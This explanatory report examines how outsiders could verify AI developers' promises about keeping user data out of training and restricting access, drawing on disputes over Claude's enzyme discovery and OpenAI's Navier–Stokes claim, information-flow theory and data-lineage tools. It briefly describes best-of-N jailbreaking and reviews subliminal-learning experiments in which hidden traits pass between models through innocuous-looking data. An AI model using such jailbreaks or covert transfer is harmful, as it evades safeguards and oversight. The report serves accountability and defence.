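# Verifying AI developers' promises about data separation and access

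## What AI developers promise about data and access

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive text from hundreds of millions of people, including questions, contracts, medical histories, computer code and unfinished research. In their published terms, they promise to keep some of this text out of the data they use to train new models, to use what they hold only for stated purposes, and to let only certain people read it. They make similar promises about access to their models, offering some of the most capable ones only to certain customers or on certain conditions. Regulators can easily read the terms, but it is harder for them to check whether a company keeps them, because the company controls the relevant machines and records.

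### The Copenhagen dispute

A disagreement in September 2026 shows the difficulty. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that its AI model, Claude, had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude did so "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude, working as agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own), spent 21 hours searching DNA data. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they identified a known type of enzyme next to a partner gene and a long array of evenly spaced repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

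Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes since 2022 and had known of the repeats for more than a year. The group had not published this work, but it had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it in the process. Mestre told The New York Times that he worried Anthropic had used this information to train later versions of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). He did not allege deliberate copying. He told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same, but that he could not demonstrate any use of his work. Recul reports that he thought it more plausible that people and prior knowledge had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic's account implied.

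Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The complaint concerned unpublished work, so the first statement does not address it. The other two do, and if both are true, they rule out the most obvious ways information could have passed from Mestre's account to Anthropic's laboratory.

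Outsiders could not tell whether the promises were true. Nobody outside could compare the Copenhagen drafts with Anthropic's report, and even a perfect match would have had an innocent explanation, since both groups were studying the same kind of viral DNA. In *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验*, a report by 张 (2026) for China's Science and Technology Daily, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety research organisation Resolution, says that AI agents may keep reaching answers before scientists do without using their private data, because accumulated human knowledge is enough to work from. The contents of the training data and the records of who had opened which conversations could have decided the question. Mestre had neither, and Anthropic, which could examine them, offered a statement.

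The statement also left part of the concern unaddressed. Tom Howarth examined this case and a similar one for the journal Science, in an article summarised in Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026). Without training a model on any conversations, a company that analysed many of them together could learn which problems were attracting attention, where researchers were stuck and which lines of work looked close to a result. Methods that hide one person among millions may also protect a small specialist field poorly, because a few people who repeatedly ask about one unusual enzyme stand out. Howarth presented this as a possible route of exposure and had no evidence that it had happened.

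A similar case involved OpenAI. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had spent about a year on problems related to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. They put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its own agents had solved the famous open problem about those equations. Buckmaster had asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. By Buckmaster's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training.

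OpenAI's position then changed. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company first said its researchers and agents had not accessed the two men's specific data, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data (data with names and other direct identifiers removed) from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Later, according to Research POP, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the pair's recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the result. That may well be right, and an investigation should lead to a firmer answer. But Buckmaster, who says he has no evidence that OpenAI used his data, was no more able to check the second answer than the first.

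### From prompt to output

Suppose a biologist pastes a page of an unpublished draft into a chatbot. The developer's promises about data and access cover what happens to that page inside the company.

The prompt consists of the page and the biologist's question. An app sends it to a server, where a program feeds it to the model. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called the model weights, and producing an answer means running the prompt through a long calculation that uses them. The calculation doesn't change the weights, so a chatbot does not learn from a conversation just by having it. When it appears to remember an earlier conversation, other software has stored notes and added them to the new prompt. The draft can shape a future model only if the company keeps the text and then trains on it.

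AI providers ordinarily keep prompts and answers. The server writes them to a log, usually with metadata such as the account, the time and the length of the exchange. Companies use these logs to show customers their history, trace faults and look for abuse. Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts or answers after responding.

Safety review uses either the log or the live exchange. Automatic classifiers, programs trained to recognise signs of misuse, score each conversation, and a high enough score raises a flag that may bring in a human reviewer. Software may therefore process the biologist's page even if no person ever opens it. Promises about who can "see" data often cover only access by people.

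If the terms allow it, engineers may then copy conversations from the log into a training dataset, perhaps after filtering them and removing names. Deleting a log entry doesn't delete the copy in the dataset. Staff or programs can also use the log to produce derived data, which is anything worked out from the original text, such as summaries, labels, topic counts or synthetic text modelled on real chats. Derived data can also go into a training dataset, or to a manager deciding which research to fund.

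During training, a program repeatedly shows the model text from the dataset, measures how badly it predicted each next piece of a word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later stages of training, which can also use user chats, reward answers that score well with human or automatic graders. The finished weights contain no index of sources, so nobody can look up the biologist's page in them, although a model sometimes memorises a passage closely enough to repeat it. More often, a single document has a faint influence spread over billions of weights, or none that anyone can detect.

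The path ends with the output, the text that the new model gives to somebody else, who may be a stranger, a competitor or the developer's own research team. The biologist sees what went in and may see what comes out. The log, the review, the dataset, the training run and the weights lie in between, inside the company or on machines it rents. The draft can also reach someone else without any training, if an employee reads the log or an agent with a search tool queries it. OpenAI's first answer to Buckmaster addressed that route but not the training route.

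### Separation, use and access

Companies make three kinds of promises about this path, and one sentence in a policy can belong to more than one kind.

Data separation is a promise that data held for one purpose or group does not reach another. The standard example is keeping customers' chats out of training. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's terms as of September 2026 allow the company to train on content from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but exclude content from business products and the API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model) by default. Whether OpenAI may train on a biologist's draft can therefore depend on which account the biologist used.

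A use restriction is a developer's promise to use the data it holds only for stated purposes. For example, under the terms for its most capable models, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days "for trust and safety purposes".

Access control is the set of rules, enforced by software or procedure, that determine which people and programs can reach given data or a given model. The same Anthropic terms control access to data by allowing only approved reviewers to read retained conversations. They also control access to models, since an organisation with a zero-retention arrangement can use the designated models only from a workspace or cloud account where it has switched retention on. Anthropic also restricts access by capability. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly on cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic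 says allow it to share the model more broadly.

A company can keep one of these promises and break another, or do something that none of them forbids. In the Copenhagen dispute, Anthropic made a separation claim (no training on transcripts) and an access claim (no access for the biology team). It made no claim about other uses of conversations, at least in the statement that the press relayed. An analyst could have counted the topics that biologists discuss and given a chart of them to a research director without contradicting either claim. Research POP notes that a contractual restriction on training need not prohibit other processing, and that agreements may deal separately with de-identified analysis, aggregated information, retention and review.

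### Anthropic's retention terms of June 2026

Anthropic's terms for its strongest models are a good running example because they are unusually specific. Claude Help Center's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* sets out the terms, which took effect on 9 June 2026. They apply to "Mythos-class" models and to later models of similar capability that Anthropic designates. They affect organisations that had zero data retention, whether they bought Claude directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They change nothing for consumer accounts, where Anthropic already kept conversations for safety purposes.

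Anthropic's reason for retaining data is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, each unremarkable alone, in the hope that one will get through. State-sponsored espionage and data extortion can also be detectable only when a classifier compares many requests, which requires storing them. This is a real argument for retention, but it means that detecting misuse conflicts with protecting customers' privacy here.

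Anthropic's description of how it protects the data it keeps contains at least five separate claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

| Subject | What Anthropic states | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for access | Employees cannot access a conversation without a flag for potential serious harm or a written request from the customer | An employee opens an unflagged conversation that no customer asked Anthropic to open |
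| Reviewers | Only a small set of approved reviewers can carry out reviews | Someone outside the approved set carries out a review |
| Export | The review tool prevents export, copying and downloading | A reviewer uses the tool to take out a copy |
| Log | A tamper-proof log records every access, and reviewers cannot suppress or modify it | An access leaves no entry, or a reviewer alters one |
| Deletion | Deletion happens automatically after 30 days, except for safety investigations and legal duties | A copy outlives the 30 days and neither exception applies |

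Some of these promises are easier to test than others. Thirty days is a specific figure, but "small" is vague, and a regulator who wanted to test that claim would first need to see the list of reviewers and the rule for getting onto it. The protection the flag gives depends on how often the classifiers flag conversations. If they flagged one in three, staff could read a great deal of ordinary business without Anthropic breaking its promise. The Help Center article doesn't give the rate. It describes the deletion exception for safety investigations as rare, also without a figure. It refers readers to a technical white paper for the threat model and the privacy controls.

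The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Someone can test the export controls by trying to copy a conversation from the review tool. The log is harder to verify because Anthropic claims that it records every access, and an inspector who reads it sees only the accesses it recorded. An engineer who maintains the storage system might be able to reach the same conversations without using the review tool, so even a tamper-proof log could be incomplete. Deletion is hard to verify for the same reason, since an empty folder is little evidence that the backups were deleted too.

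The stated purpose of retention amounts to a sixth claim. The article gives that purpose as trust and safety and does not mention training. Anthropic says elsewhere that it does not train on business customers' data by default. A reasonable reader could count training a better misuse classifier on retained prompts as a trust and safety purpose. The classifier would then be derived data, and the article does not specify whether the 30-day limit applies to it.

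When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays in the customer's cloud environment. Anthropic handles the data of customers who buy directly or through its own platform on Amazon's cloud. Eligible organisations can add encryption keys that they manage themselves and audit logs of access to their data.

Under the June terms, customers that used to have zero data retention face questions about reviewers, export and deletion. Previously, they had to trust only one claim, that no stored copy existed. If that was true, these questions did not arise.

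### What the policies allow, and who is worried

Most users have never had such an arrangement. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University studied the privacy policies of six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) as they stood in May 2025. They started with each company's main policy, followed its links to others, and opened new accounts to collect the documents a new user would see. They then coded the texts using a common scheme, drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. They needed at least six documents for OpenAI alone.

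All six companies appeared to train on their users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some did not. Some companies kept chats indefinitely. The training data could include uploaded files and sensitive information such as health and biometric data, and four of the six companies appeared to include children's chats. Companies with other large products, such as Google and Meta, disclosed that they might also use data from those products to train models or personalise the chatbot.

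The word "appeared" recurs in these findings because King and colleagues concluded that the policies often lacked essential information. Even researchers reading them line by line could not always establish what a company did. The study covers consumer chatbots but not business contracts, and its policies are from May 2025. A policy also shows what a company permits itself to do, which may be more than it does. In the Copenhagen dispute, Anthropic, one of the six companies studied, said in September 2026 that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts. This can be reconciled with its policy if Anthropic was speaking only of the model that ran the search, or only of transcripts in their raw form, or if it had not used a permission it had reserved. Its statement to the press leaves unclear which explanation is right, and the difference matters a good deal to someone like Mestre, who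 kept his drafts on a private Claude account.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promise business customers better terms, saying that by default they do not train on data from companies with enterprise contracts. But on 14 September 2026, nine days before the enzyme announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relayed a report by The Information that large customers had begun to demand assurances about their data, or to limit which models their employees could use and for which tasks. The report traced the issue to Anthropic's June change. Customers feared that data retained to catch misuse would include sensitive business information, and that their intellectual property would end up in a model.

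The customers also worried about metadata. Both developers collect it from corporate customers, and little is publicly known about it. Anthropic says that it aggregates and anonymises its usage data and does not train models on it. OpenAI says that it uses metadata only "to better understand how our services are used", which is so broad that it is hard to think of an analysis it would exclude. Nothing in the report shows that either company misused anything. The customers complained about a lack of clarity. Better drafting would address part of that complaint, but customers would still have to rely on the company's word.

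Some scientists who cannot check developers' promises have chosen not to rely on them. Mestre said that he would stop using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. 张 describes milder measures. Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproductive epigenetics at the University of Münster, now uses AI only to check code for errors, and first replaces the names of parameters and variables with generic labels so that the code reveals nothing about the experiment. Samuel Mehr of the University of Auckland has forbidden students in his laboratory to upload protected information to commercial language models. These precautions cannot prevent other people from exposing the same ideas. A reviewer could paste a confidential grant application into a chatbot, for example, a practice that the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder,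 has banned. For the most sensitive work, a laboratory can run an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, on its own computers. The laboratory then doesn't have to rely on a provider's promises about its prompts, but it needs the equipment and staff to run the model and may lose features that hosted services offer.

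## What separation means, stated exactly

A company that promises to keep customer data separate may mean any of four things. It may store customer data and research data on different machines, set permissions so that no account can open both, or assign different staff to each. Or it may mean that customer data has no influence on the research, so that the research would have gone the same way if the customers had typed something else. Customers who worry about rivals care about influence. Separate machines, permissions and staff usually reduce it, but a company can have all three and still let one group's data influence another group's work.

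Suppose a developer keeps its chats in one data centre and its biology research in another. No account can open both stores, and nobody works on both sides. Every night, a program on the chat side counts unusual technical terms and posts the 500 fastest-rising ones on the company's internal network for the team that runs the spelling checker. Three biologists at one university spend a week asking the chatbot about an obscure enzyme, so its name appears on the list. An agent on the research side, choosing which protein families to search first, finds the list, uses it as a guide to what is topical and starts with that enzyme. Nobody opened a chat or exceeded their permissions, but the agent would have started elsewhere if the three biologists had not used the chatbot.

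Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, at first mostly with military secrets in mind. Their definitions let us state what a promise of separation rules out.

### Labels and noninterference

Most access controls govern who may open a file and ignore where its contents go afterwards, as Denning pointed out in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* in 1976. Denning proposed attaching a label to every file, variable and user, together with two rules. One rule combines labels, so that a value computed from something labelled A and something labelled B gets the label A ⊕ B. The other, written →, states which flows the system permits. A program may put a value computed from objects labelled A₁, …, Aₙ into an object labelled B only if

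A₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B.

Denning's example is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each label is a set of these categories, ⊕ merges the sets, and information may flow only into an object whose label includes every category of the source. A figure computed from a medical record and a financial record carries both categories, so it cannot go into a file meant for medical information alone. Labels ordered in this way form a lattice, a structure in which any two labels have a single lowest label above them both, so a result always has one definite label. In the enzyme example, the list of terms is derived data, so it would carry the label of the chats. A system that enforced labels would have stopped the research agent from downloading it.

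Information can also flow when no data is transferred. Denning illustrates this with a one-line program: `if a = 0 then b := 0`. If b starts at 1, anyone who reads b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even when the program skips the assignment. A company could leak information in the same way by alerting researchers only when customers start asking about gene editing, because on days without an alert the researchers would learn that customers are not asking.

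Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined separation by what people can observe, without tracing the paths that information takes. In their model, a system receives commands from its users and shows each user some output. Let w be the full sequence of commands from everybody, and let ⟦w⟧ᵤ be what user u sees after it. Let p(w) be the same sequence with every command from a group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with another group, G′, if

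⟦w⟧ᵤ = ⟦p(w)⟧ᵤ for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

This is noninterference. The left side describes the actual world, the right side describes a world in which G never typed anything, and the members of G′ must see exactly the same output in both. Changing G's commands therefore makes no difference either. If w and w′ differ only in what G typed, deleting G's commands leaves the same sequence, so ⟦w⟧ᵤ = ⟦p(w)⟧ᵤ = ⟦p(w′)⟧ᵤ = ⟦w′⟧ᵤ. With customers as G and the research team as G′, the promise is that nothing customers type, or don't type, changes anything the research team can see, and the list of enzyme terms breaks that promise.

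Goguen and Meseguer say the definition covers systems that are partly or even entirely manual. They exclude what users learn outside the system and forbidden facts that someone works out from permitted ones.

### Confinement and the Chinese Wall

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives data to a service program that belongs to somebody else, and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to its owner. A customer of an AI provider is in much the same position. Wrong answers are evidence that the service is doing its job badly, but the customer will generally have no sign that it is leaking data. Mestre and Buckmaster had the same difficulty.

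Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds of channel. A service can write data to storage for its owner to read later. It can hide data in a legitimate message, such as the bill. Or it can use a covert channel, which is something never intended to carry information. For instance, a program can alternate between heavy and light use of the machine to signal to another program that measures how slowly the machine is running.

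Lampson argued that, to prevent leaks, a confined program must be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. Zero data retention is a partial version of this. Also forbidding the program to call any other program would complete the confinement, but Lampson considered that impractical. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For covert channels, he suggested a less demanding alternative: accept some leakage and limit how much information can get through.

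People remember things too, so investment firms have long barred analysts who have seen one client's confidential plans from advising that client's competitors. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into a formal access rule. It groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A new analyst may open any company's files. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst may still open Bank A's, because banks and oil companies don't compete, but can no longer open Oil Company B's. Because access depends on what the analyst has already seen, the system must record who has opened which files.

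This rule alone doesn't stop information from leaking through a third company's files. Suppose one analyst may open the files of Oil Company A and Bank A, and a colleague may open those of Oil Company B and Bank A. The first analyst copies information from the oil company's files into the bank's, and the colleague reads it there. Both have stayed within their permissions, but the colleague now knows about two competitors. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that nobody may write to one company's files while able to read another company's confidential data. *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) later used lattices to enforce the policy.

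### Why a log cannot establish noninterference

Suppose two programs each hold a secret bit, either 0 or 1. The first always outputs 1, and the second outputs its secret. If both secrets are 1, the programs leave identical logs, which record the secret as 1 and the output as 1. The first program leaks nothing and the second leaks its whole secret, but an auditor couldn't tell them apart from these logs, even if the logs were complete and accurate. The auditor would also need to know what each program would have output if its secret had been 0.

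Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, put this point in general form. They describe one run of a system as a trace, the sequence of states it passes through, and the system itself as the set T of all traces it could produce. Some rules apply to each trace separately. "No operation without the necessary rights" is one, and "no writing to the network after reading a file" is another. A single trace can break such a rule, and a good log shows where. Noninterference is different, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces exist. For a deterministic system, Clarkson and Schneider write it as

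for every t in T there is a t′ in T such that t′ has no protected inputs and t′ looks the same as t to the other side.

They call a requirement on the whole set of traces a hyperproperty.

An auditor who has only logs can therefore check access control, provided the logs are complete. The auditor can find a reviewer without approval, or a file that went from the chat store into a training dataset. But finding no such entries doesn't prove that the chats had no influence. For example, the gene-editing alert informs researchers even on days when no message appears in any log. Comparing logs from different days is of limited help, because the comparison requires two runs that differ only in the protected data, and other things also change from day to day.

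An auditor with access to the system can also run a program twice on inputs that differ only in the protected part. If the program is deterministic, different visible results refute noninterference, but no practical number of matching pairs proves it. The outputs of AI systems are usually partly random, so a difference between two runs may be due to chance. The auditor must fix the random choices or compare many runs statistically, and training a large model repeatedly is expensive.

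Analysing the program is another option. Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes a procedure that a compiler can use to prove that a program's public results do not depend on confidential input. More recently, Schneider's *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* describes how tools that engineers already use to check the high-level designs of industrial systems can also verify hyperproperties. Goguen and Meseguer had warned that, besides proving that a design is secure, someone must verify that the running code follows it.

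A company can also adopt a stricter rule that is easier to check: no program that can read chats is ever able to write anything the research side can read. Under this rule, information can't reach the research side through copied text or through the absence of an alert. An auditor can inspect the permissions that enforce the rule. However, the rule also forbids many harmless programs.

### Hard cases

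Strict noninterference gives a clear answer in each of the following cases, and the answer is often one that no working service could accept.

Usage metadata fails the test because a provider that charges by volume must know how much each customer used, and the bill changes with the prompts. Lampson thought a suitably restricted bill could carry as little as a few bits or tens of bits. For example, a monthly total that can take only 1,000 values carries at most about 10 bits, too little to convey an enzyme's structure. A record of the time and length of every request can carry far more. A promise about "metadata" is hard to evaluate if it doesn't distinguish billing totals from records of individual requests.

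Under Denning's rule, a safety classifier trained on flagged chats carries their label, and so does every score it produces. This would settle the question that Anthropic's June 2026 retention terms leave open, but the rule would be awkward to apply. If the developer uses the classifier to remove dangerous documents from its next training dataset, the next model also carries the label, because the flagged chats affected which documents stayed in the dataset, even though no text from any chat entered it. A company that followed the rule consistently would soon have to treat most of what it makes as customer data.

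Synthetic text written from private data also fails, since different originals would have produced different text, though it may not be harmful. A thousand invented complaints about late parcels reveal very little about any customer, but invented dialogues based on three people's questions about one enzyme might contain the discovery. Brewer and Nash faced the same issue with "sanitized" company information, which their policy lets everyone read. They noted that disguising a company works only if there is enough data to prevent people from identifying it, but assumed that this could be done.

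A reviewer's memory is outside the computer system. Brewer and Nash count a person as knowing only what that person has previously opened on the computer, which is crude but can be checked by an auditor. An AI developer could apply Brewer and Nash's policy by treating its own biology team as a competitor of its biology customers, so that an employee who has reviewed those customers' chats could not join the team. The developer would need enough staff for this to work, since in Brewer and Nash's model a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class.

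### Models trained on other models' outputs

Developers often train one model on text written by another. If the model that wrote the text learned from private chats, the text is derived data, even though it may look entirely unrelated to the chats. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues published experiments on an effect they named subliminal learning. The results suggest that appearance is an unreliable way to judge such a connection.

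In the experiment described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue short sequences of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then train a "student", a copy of the same base model, on the remaining sequences, without showing it the instruction about owls. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open-weight model.

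Later work found the effect fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's standard opening instruction. With that instruction, the student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers in the best configuration. Without it, the student mentioned them in about 13%, compared with 9% before training. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) found that the original method worked on only one of four models and failed to transfer phrases of several words. Altering the teacher's internal calculations directly, instead of instructing it, made the phrases more likely in the student, but their probability stayed low.

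Researchers still disagree about when transfer occurs. Nief and colleagues attributed it to low-rank adaptation, a training method that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. Feng and colleagues disputed this, concluding that training all the weights requires far more data to produce transfer. When they used about 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, a student trained with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while a student whose weights were all trainable did so only 3% of the time. Transfer strengthened with more data.

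The original experiments suggested that teacher and student had to start from the same model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) proposed that this is because the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the numbers gives the student a similar shift, which has much the same meaning only in the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, nevertheless found some transfer between different models. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. When the two had started from different weights and read their training data in a different order, 19% did. The typical increase among those 19% was under one percentage point, compared with 35 points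 for identical models.

These experiments transferred simple preferences, and none of them recovered a private document from a list of numbers, so they don't show that a rival's model could give away the Copenhagen drafts. But they do show that finding nothing suspicious when reading a dataset is weak evidence that its source had no influence. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a different trait from the one its teacher had, so testing the student may miss the influence too. An inspector therefore needs to know where a training dataset came from as well as what is in it.

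### Listing the permitted releases

A company that kept strict noninterference between its customers and everybody else could not bill by usage, warn one customer about an attack on another, or buy more computers when demand rose. Even a long prompt that slowed down somebody else's reply would count as a breach. Brewer and Nash's policy had a similar problem in a smaller setting. Kessler (1992) pointed out in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that their writing rule lets a person write to only one object, and only early in the system's life.

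The usual remedy is declassification, a deliberate and permitted release of some information across the separation. Goguen and Meseguer's definition already allows for it, because a policy can require that customers have no effect on researchers except through a set of permitted commands. *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies* (1992) extended the theory to cases where data may go from one group to another only through a third, such as a program that checks each release.

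A promise that a regulator can check therefore needs to list its permitted releases. For a chat service, some of the entries might look like this (the figures are only illustrations):

| Release | Limit stated in the promise | What an auditor could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill | One rounded total per customer, for the billing team only | The form of the bill and who receives it |
| Misuse classifier | One score per text, for blocking misuse and nothing else | Which programs call the classifier |
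| Topic counts | No topic raised by fewer than 1,000 customers | The counting program and its past output |
| Human review | No research work in the same field for a year afterwards | The review log and staff assignments |
| Synthetic text | Named training datasets only | Records of each dataset's origin |

Most of these limits apply to individual events, so logs can reveal violations. Everything outside the list must still meet the stricter test of no influence, and an auditor needs access to the programs or the permissions to check that.

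The obvious objection is that such lists turn into loopholes. A company's lawyers will want an entry for "improving our services", which is broad enough to allow any use. Even a narrow entry exempts some program from the general rule, and whoever controls that program controls what data gets out.

Goguen and Meseguer answered an early version of this objection. Security designers at the time often relied on "trusted processes", programs with permission to break the general rule. Goguen and Meseguer considered it needlessly dangerous to leave such programs unrestricted, and wanted each one to have a precise policy and be verified against it. The same answer works for AI developers. A company that bills its customers and trains classifiers already makes releases, whether or not it lists them. If it does list them, a regulator can object to a vague entry before accepting the promise, and can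 treat any unlisted release as a breach.

The reply is weaker against releases that are harmless on their own. Suppose a company publishes a topic's customer count every day, and it rises from 1,000 to 1,001 on the day a laboratory opens its account. Both figures are within the limit in the table, but anyone who knows when the laboratory joined can guess what it is working on. A limit on each release therefore also needs a limit on what all the releases reveal together, and that total is much harder to calculate.

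## Tracking data flows inside a company

A company can keep to a list of permitted releases only if it knows where its data goes. In a large company nobody knows this from memory, because thousands of engineers write programs that copy, combine and summarise one another's tables. Data lineage is a record of where a piece of data came from and which programs and datasets it passed through. Some companies also use labels like those Denning proposed in 1976 to stop programs from sending data where it should not go.

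### How labels travel

Someone first labels the data, usually a whole table or column at a time. Software then copies the label to everything that programs compute from that data. At certain boundaries, such as the start of a training job, the software checks the input labels against a set of rules and either lets the job run or blocks it.

Two main methods can determine which labels a result should carry. Static analysis examines a program's code without running it and traces which inputs could reach which outputs. It covers every branch, including those that never run, so it raises false alarms. Taint tracking follows the data while the program runs, passing the label on with each copy or calculation. It raises fewer false alarms but misses what people can learn from a branch that the program did not take. In Denning's one-line program, for example, taint tracking records nothing when the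 program skips the assignment.

Suppose an AI developer labels its chat log CHAT and its customer accounts ACCOUNT, and lists the permitted purposes for each label. An analyst joins the two tables, counts mentions of enzymes in the joined table, and passes the counts to a training job.

| Data | Labels | Permitted purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | CHAT | Answering customers, detecting abuse |
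| Accounts | ACCOUNT | Billing, detecting abuse |
| Join: each chat beside the customer's employer | CHAT, ACCOUNT | Detecting abuse |
| Aggregate: chats per employer that mention each enzyme | CHAT, ACCOUNT | Detecting abuse |
| Training job: a model trained on papers chosen using the counts | CHAT, ACCOUNT | Detecting abuse |

The joined table may be used only for abuse detection, the one purpose both labels allow. The aggregate contains no chat text, but it keeps both labels because it is derived data. The training job uses the counts to decide how many public papers about each enzyme to include. The software blocks the job because its declared purpose is to train a general model. If the job did run, the model and all its output would carry both labels.

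The check depends on the declared purpose being true. An engineer who described the same job as abuse detection would get it through.

### Legalease and Grok at Bing

Microsoft built a system of this kind for the data-analysis side of its search engine, Bing. *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems* (Sen, Guha and colleagues, 2014) describes the system after more than a year of operation. In the manual process, where a single step could take weeks, lawyers wrote the privacy policy, staff known as privacy champions explained to each team what the policy meant for its code, and auditors periodically asked developers whether they still complied.

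Legalease is a language for writing the policy as nested rules that a computer can check. A promise not to use full IP addresses for advertising becomes:

```
DENY DataType IPAddress
     UseForPurpose Advertising
EXCEPT
     ALLOW DataType IPAddress:Truncated
```

The exception allows advertising programs to use shortened addresses, which locate a user less precisely. In a small trial, twelve Microsoft employees, mostly privacy champions with little coding experience, read one page of instructions and translated nine policy clauses in about 14 minutes. They scored an average of 4.65 out of 5 for correctness, so a regulator's staff could probably learn to read such rules too.

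Grok identifies the data that the rules apply to. It analyses the code of jobs logged on Bing's computers and builds a graph linking each column of data to the columns computed from it. The team could not ask thousands of developers to label their tables, so Grok assigned provisional labels by matching column names against patterns. A search for "email" also matched a column named emailResponseRate, which held a number. One person spent a week writing the patterns and about 2,500 exclusions. Grok then copied the labels along the graph. To check them, the researchers contacted the 12 teams whose code affected the most columns. After each team had verified about 18 items, 60% of the graph had reliable labels.

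On an average day, Grok processed 77,000 jobs and 1.1 million lines of code, about a fifth of which had changed since the day before. It built the graph in 20 minutes and checked four weeks of data use against the policy in another 10.

Grok could make cautious assumptions because Bing's engineers wrote these jobs in a restricted language. Programs shared no memory, and custom functions could use only the columns passed to them. When a program selected rows by a condition, Grok counted the columns in that condition as inputs, so it caught some of the indirect flows that taint tracking misses. In a general-purpose language such as Java, the same assumptions could have spread labels to far too much data.

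Grok analysed jobs after they had run, so it did not prevent violations but gave auditors a ranked list of likely ones. It could not detect sensitive facts that a program inferred from harmless-looking data unless somebody labelled the result. Sen and colleagues had no complete set of correct labels to compare with, so they could not measure how many violations Grok missed. They acknowledged that it offered only weak guarantees against developers who deliberately mislabelled data or chose misleading column names. A company checking its own honest staff may accept that risk, but a regulator has to consider that the company itself may be dishonest. The paper reports no outside audit. Two of the researchers worked at Carnegie Mellon University, but they had helped to develop the system.

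### What Facebook's engineers could not trace

In April 2022, the news site Motherboard published an internal memo by Facebook's advertising engineers, which it had retyped to protect a source. *Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2022) reports that the engineers described building systems with "open borders". According to TechRadar's *Facebook doesn't really know where all your data goes, leak suggests*, they had too little control over how those systems used data to promise confidently that "we will not use X data for Y purpose". In a passage that FlowingData reproduces, they added that regulators wanted promises of just this kind.

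Facebook replied that it complied with privacy regulations and that the leaked document did not show otherwise, according to PhoneArena's *Leaked document warns that Facebook has no clue*. A company that cannot trace its data is not necessarily misusing it, but it would have trouble proving this to a regulator, or even to itself.

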